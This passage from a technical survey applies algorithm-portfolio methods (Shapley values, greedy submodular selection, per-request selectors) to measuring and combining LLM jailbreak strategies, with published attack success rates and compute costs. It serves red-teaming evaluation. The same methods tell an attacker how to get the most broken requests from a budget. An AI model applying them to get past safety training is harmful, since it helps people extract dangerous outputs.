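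| Strategy | Requests broken | Shapley value | Marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 9 | 3 |

Of the three measures, only the Shapley values add up to the size of the union. Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues (2016), in *Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios*, point out that the other two each assume a particular order in which strategies are added. A strategy's success count is its credit when it is added first, and its marginal contribution is its credit when it is added last. The Shapley value always lies between these two.

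Judge errors distort the marginal contribution more than the Shapley value. Suppose that a test has 20 strategies and only C truly breaks a certain request. If the judge wrongly marks 2% of failures as successes, independently for each strategy, there is a 32% chance that at least one of the other 19 also appears to break the request. When that happens, C loses all of its marginal credit for the request but usually only half of its Shapley credit. False successes on requests that no strategy breaks distort both measures equally, since a strategy with the only false success on a request gets a full point under each.

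### Blocking a strategy

Developers who see the running example's success rates would probably start by defending against A. If they block it completely and the other strategies work as before, the best single rate falls from 50% to 40%, but the union rate stays at 90% because B still succeeds on requests 1 to 4 and D on request 5. If they also block B, the union rate falls to 50%.

B's marginal contribution was zero while A was available and four requests once A was removed. A marginal contribution of zero therefore means only that other available strategies work on every request the strategy works on, so the strategy may still be harmful.

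Shapley values are no better as a guide to what to block. A and C have the two highest values, but blocking them leaves a union of 70%, whereas blocking A and B, or C and D, leaves 50%. The Shapley value divides credit fairly among strategies, but a developer choosing defences needs to know which requests would become safe. Blocking a group of strategies makes safe the requests that only strategies in that group can break, and the tester can count those directly.

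A defence against one strategy may change how often the others succeed, which would make the count inaccurate. The restatement step that Zhang and colleagues added before LlamaGuard-3, for instance, made requests hidden in program code far more successful. After adding a defence, the tester has to rerun every test in the table.

### What solver competitions found

Researchers who write solvers, programs for hard logical and mathematical problems, have used these measures for years. The best-known of these problems is satisfiability (SAT), which asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. SAT competitions rank solvers mainly by how many problems they solve, which is like ranking jailbreaks by success rate.

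Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluating Component Solver Contributions to Portfolio-Based Algorithm Selectors*, measured the marginal contributions of entrants to the 2011 competition. They built SATzilla, a program that picks a solver for each problem, then rebuilt it with one solver left out at a time. Removing Sol, which had come 11th of 24 in its category, lowered SATzilla's share of solved problems by 8.1 percentage points, the largest drop from removing any single solver. In another category, removing the winner lowered the share by only 0.4 points, while removing MPhaseSAT64, which had come ninth of 26, lowered it by 1.6.

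How often SATzilla used a solver was also a poor guide to that solver's importance. EagleUP accounted for 51.3% of the problems that SATzilla solved in a third category, but its marginal contribution was 2.2 points, because other solvers could solve nearly all of the same problems.

These losses depend partly on how well SATzilla chooses. Removing Sol would have lowered the score by 6.4 points if the choice for each problem were perfect. This perfect chooser is called the virtual best solver, and its score is the counterpart of the union rate. A jailbreak tester who works from the outcome table gets this second kind of figure.

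Rahwan and Michalak (2013), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Measure Contributions in Algorithm Portfolios*, argued for replacing the marginal contribution with the Shapley value, and Fréchette and colleagues then applied it to four SAT competitions. The most striking case is minipure, a solver from 2013 that came third from last among the 28 in its category. It solved 156 problems, while the winner solved 231. At least one other solver could solve all but one of those 156, so minipure's marginal contribution was tiny too. But its Shapley value was the second highest, at 17.5 compared with the leader's 21.6, because most other solvers failed on many of the problems it solved. A jailbreak strategy with a similar record would look unimportant both in a list of success rates and in a list of unique successes.

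The Shapley value doesn't always change the ranking. In the 2014 category for randomly generated problems, the ten solvers ranked in the same order by Shapley value as by number of problems solved. Testers can't tell beforehand whether their case will be like this one or like minipure's.

Weak solvers have also been valuable partners in competitions for other kinds of puzzle. In *A portfolio-based analysis method for competition results*, Dang (2022) looked at the MiniZinc Challenge, where solvers handle scheduling and similar problems. In one category of the 2021 contest, the winner alone achieved 49.8% of the score of all the entrants combined. Adding Yuck, which ranked second to last, raised this to 62.0%, more than any other solver would have.

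In *A case study of algorithm selection for the traveling thief problem*, Wagner, Lindauer and colleagues (2016) found an even sharper contrast among 21 algorithms run on 9,720 problems. The algorithm CS2SA had the lowest average score and the lowest Shapley value, but the highest marginal contribution. It gave no answer on 6,284 problems, each scored as −1, which explains much of its low standing on the first two measures. On some of the other problems, it outperformed every other algorithm. An outcome table has no negative entries, so a jailbreak that often fails outright gets no penalty beyond the missed successes.

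### Credit for getting there first

The ordinary Shapley value treats all strategies as if they had appeared at the same time. This can give too little credit to an old strategy that later ones have copied. *Quantifying Algorithmic Improvements over Time* (Kotthoff, Fréchette and colleagues, 2018) proposed a *temporal Shapley value*, which averages only over orders in which earlier work joins before later work. For a union rate, the point for each broken request is still split equally, but only among the earliest group of strategies to break it.

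If B and C in the running example date from 2023 and A and D from 2024, B gets full credit for requests 1 to 4 and C for requests 6 to 8. A and D split the credit for request 5, and D gets full credit for request 9. The temporal values are 0.5 for A, 4 for B, 3 for C and 1.5 for D. A still has the highest success rate, but it added only request 5 to what an attacker could already do.

Kotthoff and colleagues compared 38 SAT solvers from 2007 to 2014 on random problems. The 2014 solver dimetheus ranked first by ordinary Shapley value but ninth by temporal Shapley value, because strong earlier solvers could already handle many of the problems it did best on. The sum of the temporal values for one year's solvers measures how much they improved on what the field could already do. This sum was almost zero for 2013 and rose again in 2014.

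The same yearly total would be useful for jailbreaks, as it would show whether new papers had added new capabilities. But it would need a caveat, because developers train new models to resist published attacks, whereas a SAT problem from 2007 is as hard as it ever was. An old strategy that the current model has learned to refuse gets no credit in that model's table, however important it was, and its successors get too much. To compare the originality of strategies, a tester would need a model that predates all of them.

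### Near-duplicates and families

Jailbreak test sets contain many near-duplicates, because one idea leads to many templates, settings and follow-up papers. A good measure of complementarity shouldn't change much when someone adds another near-duplicate.

The marginal contribution fails this test. If an exact copy of C is added to the running example, C's marginal contribution drops from two requests to zero, and the copy's is also zero, because both break the same requests. D, with one request, is then the only strategy with any marginal contribution. Fréchette and colleagues found such a pair in the 2014 SAT competition, where the solvers Riss and Riss.1 had identical scores and marginal contributions of zero. Their Shapley values were 6.9 each, enough to show that one of them might be worth including in a portfolio.

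The Shapley value copes better, but copies still distort it. With a second copy of A in the running example, three strategies share each of requests 1 to 4, and three share request 5:

| Strategy | Shapley value | With a copy of A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 1.67 |
| Copy of A | – | 1.67 |
| B | 2 | 1.33 |
| C | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| D | 2 | 1.83 |

A drops from joint first to third, although it works exactly as well as before. Together, A and its copy get 3.33 points, up from 2.5, and the extra points come from B and D. With nine copies of A in all, the copies would get 4.5 points together and B would get 0.4. A tester who happens to include many templates of one kind would overestimate how much that kind matters and conclude that each of its templates hardly matters.

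The remedy is to group related strategies into families and calculate credit for each family, counting a family as successful on a request if any member succeeds. With A and B as one family and C and D on their own, the Shapley values are 4.5, 2.5 and 2, and the marginal contributions are 4, 2 and 1. Adding copies of A to its family doesn't change these figures. A developer who blocked the whole family would reduce the union by the family's marginal contribution, from nine requests to five.

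The best evidence for grouping comes from the 2012 analysis of SATzilla. Two versions of a solver called March performed almost identically, and their marginal contributions were 0.0 and 0.2 points, but removing both lowered performance by 4.0 points. In the same category, the individual contributions of six solvers that search by making small local changes add up to about 8 points, but removing all six lowered performance by 22.5 points. Dropping these six because their individual contributions were small would have lost more than a fifth of the solvable problems.

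To also report a figure for each strategy, the tester can split each request's point equally among the families that break it, then split each family's share among its successful members. The result is called the Owen value in game theory. With the copy of A included, A and the copy get 1.58 each and B gets 1.33, while C and D still get 2.5 and 2.

Grouping strategies into families takes judgement. It is safer to group them by how they work, for instance by starting from the seven kinds in the *SoK* survey, than by similar results alone. By Eckhardt and Lee's argument, two unrelated strategies can have similar results merely because both succeed on the easy requests. The outcome table is still useful as a check. When Wagner and colleagues grouped their algorithms by how closely the scores matched across problems, the clusters largely followed the algorithms' history, and those that shared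 a component or a general approach ended up in the same cluster.

That check would matter for the encoding test on Llama-3.1-8B. All 36 configurations belong to one published strategy, so a tester would naturally put them in one family. That would be reasonable on Mistral-7B, where the plain-English configurations accounted for nearly all of the union, but on Llama it would hide a difference between plain and encoded requests. Testers should fix the families before they see the results, and publish the outcome table so readers can try a different grouping.

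## Choosing a set of strategies under a limited budget

Few testers have the budget to run every known strategy on every request. The rest have to choose a portfolio, one set of strategies for the whole test. The strategies with the highest individual success rates rarely make the best set. The idea of judging a set as a whole comes from finance, where Markowitz (1952) worked out in *Portfolio Selection* how an investor should combine assets.

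### Investors and attackers

A portfolio's expected return is a weighted average of its assets' expected returns, so it can't exceed the best of them. An investor who cared only about expected return would therefore put all the money into one asset. Markowitz rejected that rule because it never favours diversification, and proposed that investors want a high expected return and a low variance. With $X_i$ for the share of the money in asset $i$ and $\sigma_{ij}$ for the covariance between the returns of assets $i$ and $j$, the variance of the portfolio is

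$$V=\sum_i\sum_j X_iX_j\,\sigma_{ij}.$$

For $N$ assets in equal amounts, this becomes

$$V=\frac1N\,(\text{average variance})+\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)(\text{average covariance}).$$

Adding assets shrinks the first term but not the second. Markowitz (1976) calls this limit the "law of the average covariance" in *Markowitz Revisited*. If every asset has a variance of 1, a portfolio of sixty with covariances of 0.5 has a variance of 0.51, while a portfolio of five with covariances of 0.1 has a variance of 0.28. Markowitz's 1952 example was a portfolio of sixty railway shares, which are likely to do badly at the same time. An asset's value to an investor depends on what the investor already holds, just as strategy B in the running example is worth nothing to an attacker who has A.

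Returns combine differently for an attacker than for an investor. An investor adds up the returns on all the assets, so a bad one lowers the total. An attacker needs only one success per request, so a strategy that fails only uses up the tries spent on it. Diversification can make an investor's return steadier, but it can't raise the expected return above that of the best asset. It does raise the attacker's success rate, from 50% with A alone to 80% with A and C.

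A tester can't choose a set of strategies by putting the covariances between their failures into Markowitz's portfolio formula, because pairwise covariances don't determine how often at least one of three or more strategies succeeds.

### Portfolios of algorithms

Huberman, Lukose and Hogg (1997) brought the idea to computing in *An Economics Approach to Hard Computational Problems*. They used economic notions of risk to combine existing algorithms into programs they describe as "unequivocally preferable" to any of the components. In the simplest kind of algorithm portfolio, several programs work on the same problem and all stop when the first one finishes. Such a portfolio is closer to jailbreaking than to investing, because only the best result counts.

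In *Algorithm Portfolio Design*, a 1997 conference paper that went online in 2013, Gomes and Selman (2013) tested such portfolios on a puzzle in which a program must fill a 20-by-20 grid so that each symbol appears exactly once in every row and column. The program makes some choices at random, so its running time varies. They ran four versions of the program 10,000 times each and counted how often each had to undo a choice. One version, the fast starter, was the most likely to finish with no more than about five undone choices. Another, the steady version, did better beyond that.

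With $n_1$ copies of one version and $n_2$ of the other, the chance that the whole portfolio is still running after $x$ steps is

$$P(X>x)=P(A_1>x)^{n_1}\,P(A_2>x)^{n_2},$$

where $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the numbers of steps that single copies need. The best mix changed with the number of processors. With two, two copies of the steady version had both the lowest average time and the lowest spread. With five, swapping two of the steady copies for fast starters improved the average at the price of a slightly larger spread. With twenty, the best portfolio was twenty fast starters, because at least one of them was likely to get lucky early.

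The best small portfolio of programs is not always part of the best large one, and running copies of one program can beat running a mix. Repeating one jailbreak can also beat a mix when the model's answers vary between tries. Gomes and Selman also found that a single version often did better than the others over the whole range of running times, in which case mixing had no benefit. *Algorithm portfolios* (2001) is their later journal article on the subject.

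In *Learning Parallel Portfolios of Algorithms*, Petrik gives each algorithm $j$ a share $r_j$ of the computing time and maximises

$$\sum_i \max_j\, p_j(r_j,x_i)\qquad\text{with}\qquad \sum_j r_j=1,$$

where $p_j(r_j,x_i)$ is how well algorithm $j$ does on problem $x_i$ with that share. The shares add up to 1, like an investor's money, but the maximum inside the sum is the one in the union rate. Petrik points out that this maximum rules out standard optimisation methods. The problem is easier when each strategy is simply in the portfolio or out of it.

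### Diminishing returns and the greedy rule

Let $R(S)$ again be the number of requests that at least one strategy in the set $S$ breaks. A function of sets is *submodular*, or has diminishing returns, if adding a strategy to a set gains at least as much as adding it to any larger set that contains the first one:

$$R(S\cup\{s\})-R(S)\ \ge\ R(T\cup\{s\})-R(T)\qquad\text{whenever } S\subseteq T.$$

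The union has this property because the left side counts the requests that $s$ breaks but no strategy in $S$ does, and enlarging $S$ can only remove requests from that count. For example, strategy D adds three requests when chosen first, two when chosen after A, and one when chosen after A and C.

This suggests a *greedy* rule, in which the tester starts with an empty set and keeps adding the strategy that breaks the most new requests. In the running example, this gives the order A, C, D, with the totals of 5, 8 and 9 requests seen earlier. The rule never picks B, which a ranking by success rate would put second. (Shapley values don't help here either, since they rank B and D equally.)

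The greedy rule doesn't always find the best set. Suppose strategy X breaks requests 1 to 3, Y breaks 4 to 6 and Z breaks 2 to 5. If the budget allows two strategies, the rule picks Z first and ends up with a pair that breaks five requests, but X and Y together break all six.

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that the rule can't do much worse than this. Let $R^*$ be the largest number of requests that any $k$ strategies can break, and $R_j$ the number the greedy set breaks after $j$ picks. Adding the whole of the best set to the greedy set would gain at least $R^*-R_j$ requests. By diminishing returns, at least one of its $k$ strategies must gain at least $1/k$ of that by itself, and the greedy pick gains at least as much. The shortfall therefore shrinks at every step:

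$$R^*-R_{j+1}\ \le\ \Big(1-\frac1k\Big)(R^*-R_j).$$

After $k$ picks,

$$R_k\ \ge\ \Big[1-\Big(1-\frac1k\Big)^k\Big]R^*\ \ge\ \Big(1-\frac1e\Big)R^*.$$

The guarantee is 75% of the best possible coverage for two strategies, about 70% for three, and at least $1-1/e$ (about 63%) for any number.

A tester can often prove a stronger guarantee from the outcome table. Because returns diminish, no set of $k$ strategies can break more requests than the greedy set's total plus the $k$ largest gains available from adding one more strategy. The greedy pair, A and C, breaks eight requests. Adding D would break one more and adding B would break no more, so no pair can break more than nine. Eight is therefore at least 89% of the best possible total, and in fact no pair breaks more than eight.

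A small test needs no guarantee, because a computer can check every possible subset of the strategies. Twenty strategies have about a million subsets. But the 1,500 attack variants that FAR.AI built for its leaderboard contain more than 60 trillion sets of five, so a tester choosing among them would need the greedy rule or a similar method.

### When strategies differ in cost

Suppose that running A, B, C and D on a request uses 1, 1, 6 and 2 units of the budget. A natural change to the greedy rule is to pick the strategy that adds the most new requests per unit. A still comes first, with five requests for one unit. D would then add two new requests for two units and C would add three for six, so D comes second and C last. The running totals are 5, 7 and 9 requests for 1, 3 and 9 units.

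The next table compares the two rules at four budgets. Each rule stops at the first pick it can't afford.

| Budget per request | Most new requests (A, C, D) | Most new requests per unit (A, D, C) | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

With a budget of 7, the second rule picks A and D, which leaves four units, too few for C. The loss can be far worse. If one strategy takes 1 unit and breaks one request, and another takes 100 units and breaks 99, a tester with 100 units who follows the rule picks the first and has too few units left for the second.

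The guarantee is therefore weaker when it accounts for how much of the budget each strategy uses. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) prove in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* that the set reaches at least $1-1/e$ of the best coverage possible with the part of the budget the rule has used, which may be much less than the full budget.

A tester who first discards any strategy that exceeds the budget on its own, then takes the better of the greedy set and the best single strategy, is sure of about 32% of the best coverage possible with the full budget. If the tester followed the greedy rule one pick too far, the oversized set would reach at least 63% of the best possible coverage. That set consists of the greedy set, which fits the budget, and one more strategy, so one of the two must reach at least half of the 63%. Khuller, Moss and Naor showed in 1999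 that repeating the greedy search from every set of three strategies that fits the budget brings the guarantee back to 63%. Liu and colleagues cite a proof that no fast method can guarantee more than that for problems of this general kind, unless P = NP.

The order also matters if the tester stops working on a request after the first success. In the order A, D, C, the tester runs A on ten requests, D on the five that remain and C on the last three, for a total of 38 units. The order A, C, D takes 44 units, and running all three strategies on every request takes 90. Liu and colleagues also state a guarantee for this case. If the budget is unlimited, the greedy order's expected total is at most four times the lowest possible. But stopping early leaves gaps in the outcome table, as it does with AutoAttack.

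### Measuring the cost of a jailbreak

Real strategies can differ far more in the computation they need than those in the example. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured this computation in floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Running a model with $N$ parameters on $L$ tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about $2NL$ operations, and calculating a gradient takes about another $4NL$.

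The three kinds of attack compared need different amounts of computation per step. The template attack applies one of eight ready-made templates at random, so each step requires only the model's answer and the judge's verdict. Automated rewriting also uses a second model. Gradient search, which needs access to the model's internals, tests 128 candidate changes per step.

For each attack, Ehghaghi and colleagues plot the share of requests broken against the average computing spent per request, then find the amount of computing at which the share reaches 50%. The next table shows some of their results on 200 HarmBench requests, with up to ten steps per request. Computing is in trillions of operations, and a dash means the attack never reached 50%.

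| Model | Templates: ASR | Computing to 50% | Rewriting: ASR | Computing to 50% | Gradient search: ASR | Computing to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, trained on example answers | 50% | 52 | 42% | – | 31% | – |
| then on preferences between answers | 67% | 41 | 75% | 80 | 52% | 521 |
| then on tasks with checkable answers | 90% | 26 | 79% | 72 | 54% | 504 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 99% | 8 | 99% | 16 | 99% | 20 |
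| Qwen2.5 7B | 94% | 23 | 97% | 39 | 73% | 400 |
| Qwen3 4B | 86% | 21 | 98% | 31 | 36% | – |
| Qwen3 4B with safety training | 83% | 25 | 75% | 45 | 67% | 189 |

The most successful attack does not always need the least computing. On the ordinary Qwen3 4B, rewriting succeeded on 98% of requests and templates on 86%, but templates needed only about two thirds as much computing to succeed on half of them. An attacker with a small computing budget would start with templates, while one with a larger budget might prefer rewriting.

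Tulu 3 was most resistant to attack after training on example answers. The two later training stages, which aimed at other goals as well as safety, undid part of that protection. Safety training increased the computing needed to break Qwen3 4B with templates and rewriting but greatly reduced it for gradient search. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that this is because the training used adversarial prompts in ordinary language, whereas gradient search finds strings that look nothing like ordinary language. The computing needed also varied by topic. On the safety-trained model, templates needed about five times as much to reach 50% on harassment as on cybercrime.

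A further test used gradient search on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to produce prompts, which were then sent to Qwen3 8B. The prompts succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests, and running more search steps on the small model soon stopped helping. On JailbreakBench they succeeded on 6%. The other findings were much the same on the two benchmarks, which overlap.

Gradient search took 20 times as much compute against the largest Qwen2.5 as against the smallest. Much of that increase comes from running the larger model, which has 15 times as many parameters and needs about 15 times as much compute to run. The fall in ASR from 99% to 73% is better evidence of greater resistance.

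The figures for templates have a different problem. They include the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model, which accounts for nearly all the computing in a template step on the smallest target and most of it on the 7-billion-parameter one. An attacker who can recognise a useful answer without a judge would pay much less. (Ehghaghi and colleagues also report an "average efficiency" in risk per trillion operations, but their formula for it gives a plain average risk, so it is hard to interpret.)

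The main gap for choosing a portfolio is that the paper scores each attack separately and doesn't report how often at least one of the three succeeds. The template attack is already a small portfolio, since its ten steps draw on eight templates. Gradient search also got only ten steps, though testers often run it for hundreds. Still, the results show that a tester can't use the same compute estimates for every model. Reaching 50% by gradient search took about 2.4 times as much compute as with templates on the smallest Qwen2.5, and about 18 times as much on the largest.

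### AutoAE

Liu and colleagues built AutoAE, a tool that applies the cost-weighted greedy rule to attacks on image classifiers. Each candidate pairs an attack with a number of search steps, so the tool selects both which attacks to include and how long to run each one. In each round, it adds the candidate that fools the classifier on the most new pictures per step.

The selection method chose from 11 attacks, each available at eight lengths, with a limit of 1,000 steps in total. It chose one portfolio for each of two limits on how much an attack may alter a picture, using 5,000 training pictures and one defended classifier per limit. These classifiers were not especially strong, ranking 49th and 14th on their RobustBench leaderboards. Removing shorter runs of attacks that also appeared at greater length left portfolios of four and three attacks.

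Liu and colleagues then ran the portfolios, unchanged, on 45 of the top defences in RobustBench, using test pictures they had not used in the selection. For 29 of the defences, the portfolios gave a lower robust accuracy than anyone had found before. Most of the improvements were tiny, with 22 under 0.1 percentage points and the largest 3.3 points, which fits the small gaps in AutoAttack's results. The more useful result is that portfolios chosen on two middling defences also worked on stronger ones.

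Liu and colleagues warn that the method may do badly if the candidate attacks are too similar, or if the defence is so weak that good and bad portfolios both succeed on nearly everything.

### Jailbreak Distillation

The closest equivalent for language models selects individual prompts instead of strategies. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) ran existing attacks on four small open models, using the 200 standard requests in HarmBench, and pooled the resulting prompts. It then selected 500 prompts based on how many of the four models each one broke, and tested them on other models.

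Their stated objective is *effectiveness*, the share of prompts that succeed, averaged over models. They also report *versatility*, the share of requests on which at least one selected prompt succeeds, which is a union rate. Here are the results of four selection rules for single-message attacks, averaged over ten models that played no part in the selection:

| Selection rule | Prompts that succeed | Requests with a prompt in the set | Union rate |
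|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 53.1% | 95% | 66.7% |
| Highest success on the four models | 81.8% | 77.5% | 66.9% |
| Best prompts for each request in turn | 73.3% | 100% | 85.4% |
| Best prompt for each request, then highest success | 80.3% | 100% | 81.0% |

Choosing the most successful prompts raised effectiveness by almost 29 points over random choice but did not change the union rate. Many of the 500 prompts were for requests that were easy to jailbreak, and 22.5% of the requests had no prompt at all. This is the same mistake as picking B after A. Taking requests in turn instead lowered effectiveness by 8.5 points and raised the union rate by 18.5 points. All four sets contain 500 prompts, so the differences don't come from extra tries.

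With attacks that unfold over several messages, choosing the most successful prompts gave a union rate of 76.1%, compared with 59.5% for choosing at random. Taking requests in turn gave a higher rate, 85.5%.

The prompts generally carried over to new models. In a wider test of the most effective set, 10 of 13 new models had a higher ASR than the average for the four models used to select the prompts. A Llama model with a special defence against jailbreaks was a clear exception, with an ASR of 7.0%. A set chosen on ordinary models may therefore reveal little about a well-defended model.

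Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues used different models for selection and testing but the same 200 requests for both. Their results are therefore evidence of how well the selected attacks work on new models, but not on new requests.

### Choosing on some requests and scoring on others

The greedy rule takes the outcome table as given, just as Markowitz's paper on choosing a portfolio takes the investor's beliefs about future returns as given. But the requests in a test are a sample of what attackers might ask for, so some strategies will look good on that sample by luck.

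Suppose that 30 strategies each have an independent 10% chance of success on every request. In a test with 100 requests, the best of them will succeed on about 17%. If the tester uses the greedy rule to choose three strategies, those three will together break about 43% of the test requests, because at each step the rule picks the strategy that happened to break the most requests not yet broken. On new requests, any three of the strategies would break only $1-0.9^3$, or about 27%.

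The error grows with the number of portfolios the tester could have chosen. If the requests are a random sample of size $n$ and there are $N$ possible portfolios, a standard bound says that with 95% probability every measured union rate is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(40N)}{2n}}$$

of its true value. There are 4,060 ways to choose three strategies from 30, and the bound then requires about 2,400 requests to guarantee an error of at most five points. For a single portfolio chosen in advance, about 740 are enough.

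The remedy is to choose the portfolio on one set of requests and measure its union rate on another. When requests are scarce, the tester can divide them into five groups, choose a portfolio using four and score it on the fifth, then repeat until each group has been used once for scoring. The average score estimates how well the selection method does, even if it picks a slightly different portfolio each time. Wei and colleagues used 317 further requests for a similar purpose.

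The best single rate needs this correction because the tester identifies the best strategy from the same results, but the union over a full list of strategies fixed before the test doesn't, since the tester hasn't selected anything. The gaps researchers have measured between the two rates may therefore slightly underestimate the gaps on new requests.

The requests used to choose a portfolio of strategies must not overlap with those used to score it. A tester who chose a portfolio on HarmBench and scored it on JailbreakBench would first have to remove the requests the two benchmarks share. Reworded versions of one request should also be kept in the same set. Separating the requests doesn't correct for a faulty judge. If the judge tends to mistake one strategy's failures for successes, both sets will overstate that strategy's value.

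## Choosing a strategy for each request

A portfolio gives every request the same list of strategies. An attacker with only one try per request can beat the best single rate only by picking different strategies for different requests. The union rate is the success rate of an attacker who tries every strategy on the list, and also of one who always picks a working strategy on the first try when one exists. How close a real attacker with one try can come to that rate depends on whether anything about a request shows in advance which strategy will work on it.

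### Rice's selection problem

*The Algorithm Selection Problem* (Rice, 1975) formalised this kind of choice for any task that several algorithms can perform. The user has a set of problem instances, a set of algorithms and a measure of how well each algorithm does on each instance. Before running any algorithm, the user computes *features* of the instance, such as its size, and uses a rule to choose an algorithm from those features. The problem is to find the rule with the best expected performance.

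For jailbreaks, the instances are requests, the algorithms are strategies and the rule is a *selector*. The performance of strategy $s$ on request $i$ is the outcome table's entry, $y_{is}$. Features might include the request's topic, its length or its *embedding*, a list of numbers that a language model computes to represent the meaning of a text. With $x_i$ for the features of request $i$ and $g$ for the selector, the success rate with one try per request is

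$$r_g=\frac1n\sum_i y_{i,\,g(x_i)}.$$

The single best solver gives every request the strategy with the highest overall ASR, so it achieves the best single rate. The virtual best solver achieves the union rate, and is called "virtual" because nobody knows how to build it.

A selector has to treat two requests with the same features alike. The most it could achieve is therefore to pick, for each group $G$ of requests with the same features, the strategy that succeeds most often in that group:

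$$\frac1n\sum_G\ \max_s\ \sum_{i\in G}y_{is}.$$

This limit equals the best single rate if all requests have the same features, and the union rate if every request has different features. Suppose the only feature in the running example is the topic, and requests 1 to 5 are about fraud and 6 to 10 about weapons. The best selector would use A for fraud and C for weapons, and succeed on eight requests. Finer features raise the limit but leave fewer requests in each group to learn from, so a selector that looks perfect on old requests may do badly on new ones.

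### The share of the gap closed

The usual score for a selector is the share of the gap between the best single rate $b$ and the union rate $U$ that it closes:

$$\frac{r_g-b}{U-b}.$$

In the running example, a selector that uses A on requests 1 to 5 and D on the rest succeeds on seven requests. The best single strategy succeeds on five and the union contains nine, so this selector closes half of the gap. A score below zero means the attacker would have done better using A every time. *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017* (Lindauer, van Rijn and Kotthoff, 2018) instead reports the share of the gap that remains, so its best possible score is 0.

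This score is more useful than a count of how often the selector picks the top strategy. Using B instead of A on request 1 makes no difference, because both succeed, but on request 9 only D succeeds. Lindauer and colleagues point out that the choice of algorithm matters a great deal when all but one fail and hardly at all when they all do about equally well.

The score can be unfair to a selector when results vary at random. Suppose that four strategies each have an independent 50% chance of success on every request. No selector can then average more than a 50% success rate with one try per request. But a tester who runs each strategy once will measure a union rate of about 94%, so the selector will appear to fall 44 points short of a rate it could not have reached. Lindauer and colleagues found this problem in one of their own data sets, which recorded single runs of highly randomised solvers,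 and planned to withdraw it.

### How SATzilla chooses

SATzilla, one of the best-known selectors, picks a solver for each logical formula. Xu, Hutter and colleagues (*SATzilla*, 2011) designed it as an alternative to what they call the "winner-take-all" approach, in which a user tests every solver on sample problems and from then on runs only the one with the best average.

SATzilla's developers ran every candidate solver on a set of training problems, recorded the running times and computed features of each problem, such as the number of variables. For each solver, they fitted a formula that predicts the logarithm of its running time from a weighted sum of features and products of pairs of features. Given a new problem, SATzilla computes the features, predicts a running time for every solver and runs the one with the shortest prediction. A jailbreak selector of this design would predict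 each strategy's chance of success instead of a running time.

SATzilla limits the damage from bad predictions in several ways. It first runs two solvers briefly, which solves many easy problems before it computes any features. If it can't compute the features, it uses a backup solver, and if the chosen solver crashes, it runs the next best. The developers also drop any solver that SATzilla does better without. Having fewer options can help a selector whose predictions are imperfect, whereas removing a strategy can never raise a union rate.

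SATzilla won three gold medals, one silver and one bronze in the 2007 SAT Competition.

### How much of the gap selectors close

In the 2014 SAT Competition, the best of 35 solvers solved 77% of 300 problems, while choosing the best solver for each problem would have solved 92%. In *ASlib*, Bischl, Kerschke and colleagues (2015) collected 17 such data sets from six fields so that researchers could compare selectors, the methods that choose a solver for each problem, without rerunning any solvers. They also tested seven simple selectors, measuring the gap in average running time and counting each unsolved problem as ten times the time limit.

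The best selector used random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, to predict each solver's running time. On average it closed 65% of the gap, but its results ranged from 1% on one set of industrial problems to 91% on a set of constraint problems. The other six closed between 22% and 52% on average, and on some data sets they did worse than the single best solver. These averages may overstate how well selection works, because most of the data sets came from papers that had already reported success with it.

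Only a few features seem to matter. When Bischl and colleagues added features one at a time, keeping those that helped most, they ended up with between three and nine per data set, and these gave better scores than the full sets of up to 193. (They warn that the comparison may be somewhat too favourable to the small sets.)

The winners of two open competitions did about as well as the random forests. They closed about 63% of the gap in 2015 and 62% in 2017, though the 2017 data sets were more varied. Two of the eight entries in 2017 did worse on average than the single best solver. The 2017 winner was also lucky on one data set, where it closed almost the whole gap. When Lindauer and colleagues reran it there with 1,500 random seeds, fewer than 1% of the runs did that well. With its median score on that data set, it would have come third overall.

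On Qwen2.5-VL-7B without a guard, Zhang and colleagues found that the best single disguise succeeded on 59% of requests, while at least one disguise succeeded on 89%. A jailbreak selector that closed 60% of this gap would succeed on about 77% of requests with one try. But researchers have spent years finding informative features of logical formulas, and requests may have no features that are as informative.

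### The cost of features

Computing features can take more time than it saves. For some industrial SAT problems, computing certain features takes more than half the time allowed. In one of the data sets that Bischl and colleagues collected, computing a group of ten features took almost nine seconds per problem on average and failed on 37% of the problems. *Simple Algorithm Portfolio for SAT* (2011) explains that SATzilla therefore predicts how long the features will take before it computes them.

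A closer parallel to jailbreaking is black-box optimisation, where a program searches for the best value of an unknown function and can learn about the function only by evaluating it at chosen points. Evaluations used to compute features are no longer available for the search. In *On the Influence of the Feature Computation Budget on Per-Instance Algorithm Selection* (2026), van der Blom and Vermetten varied how much of the budget was used for features across 1,440 combinations of problems, algorithms and budgets. Selection beat the single best solver in most of them, even when features took a quarter of the budget. On average, about 20% of the selector's shortfall from the virtual best solver came from using evaluations on features.

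Selection did badly in one group of tests with 22 algorithms. One algorithm was very good on most of the problems, and too few problems suited the other algorithms for the selector to learn when to choose them. A jailbreak selector would face the same difficulty in Wei and colleagues' tests of GPT-4, where the best strategy succeeded on 93% of the larger set of requests.

Reading a request's topic or computing its embedding uses no tries, because the target model isn't involved. An attacker could also send the plain request first and use the model's reply as a feature, but that takes a try. Suppose an attacker in the running example has two tries per request. Running A and then C succeeds on eight requests. Using the first try to send the plain request would succeed on nine if the reply perfectly revealed which strategy to use next, so a reply that was a much less reliable guide would leave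 the attacker worse off.

### Learning from one result at a time

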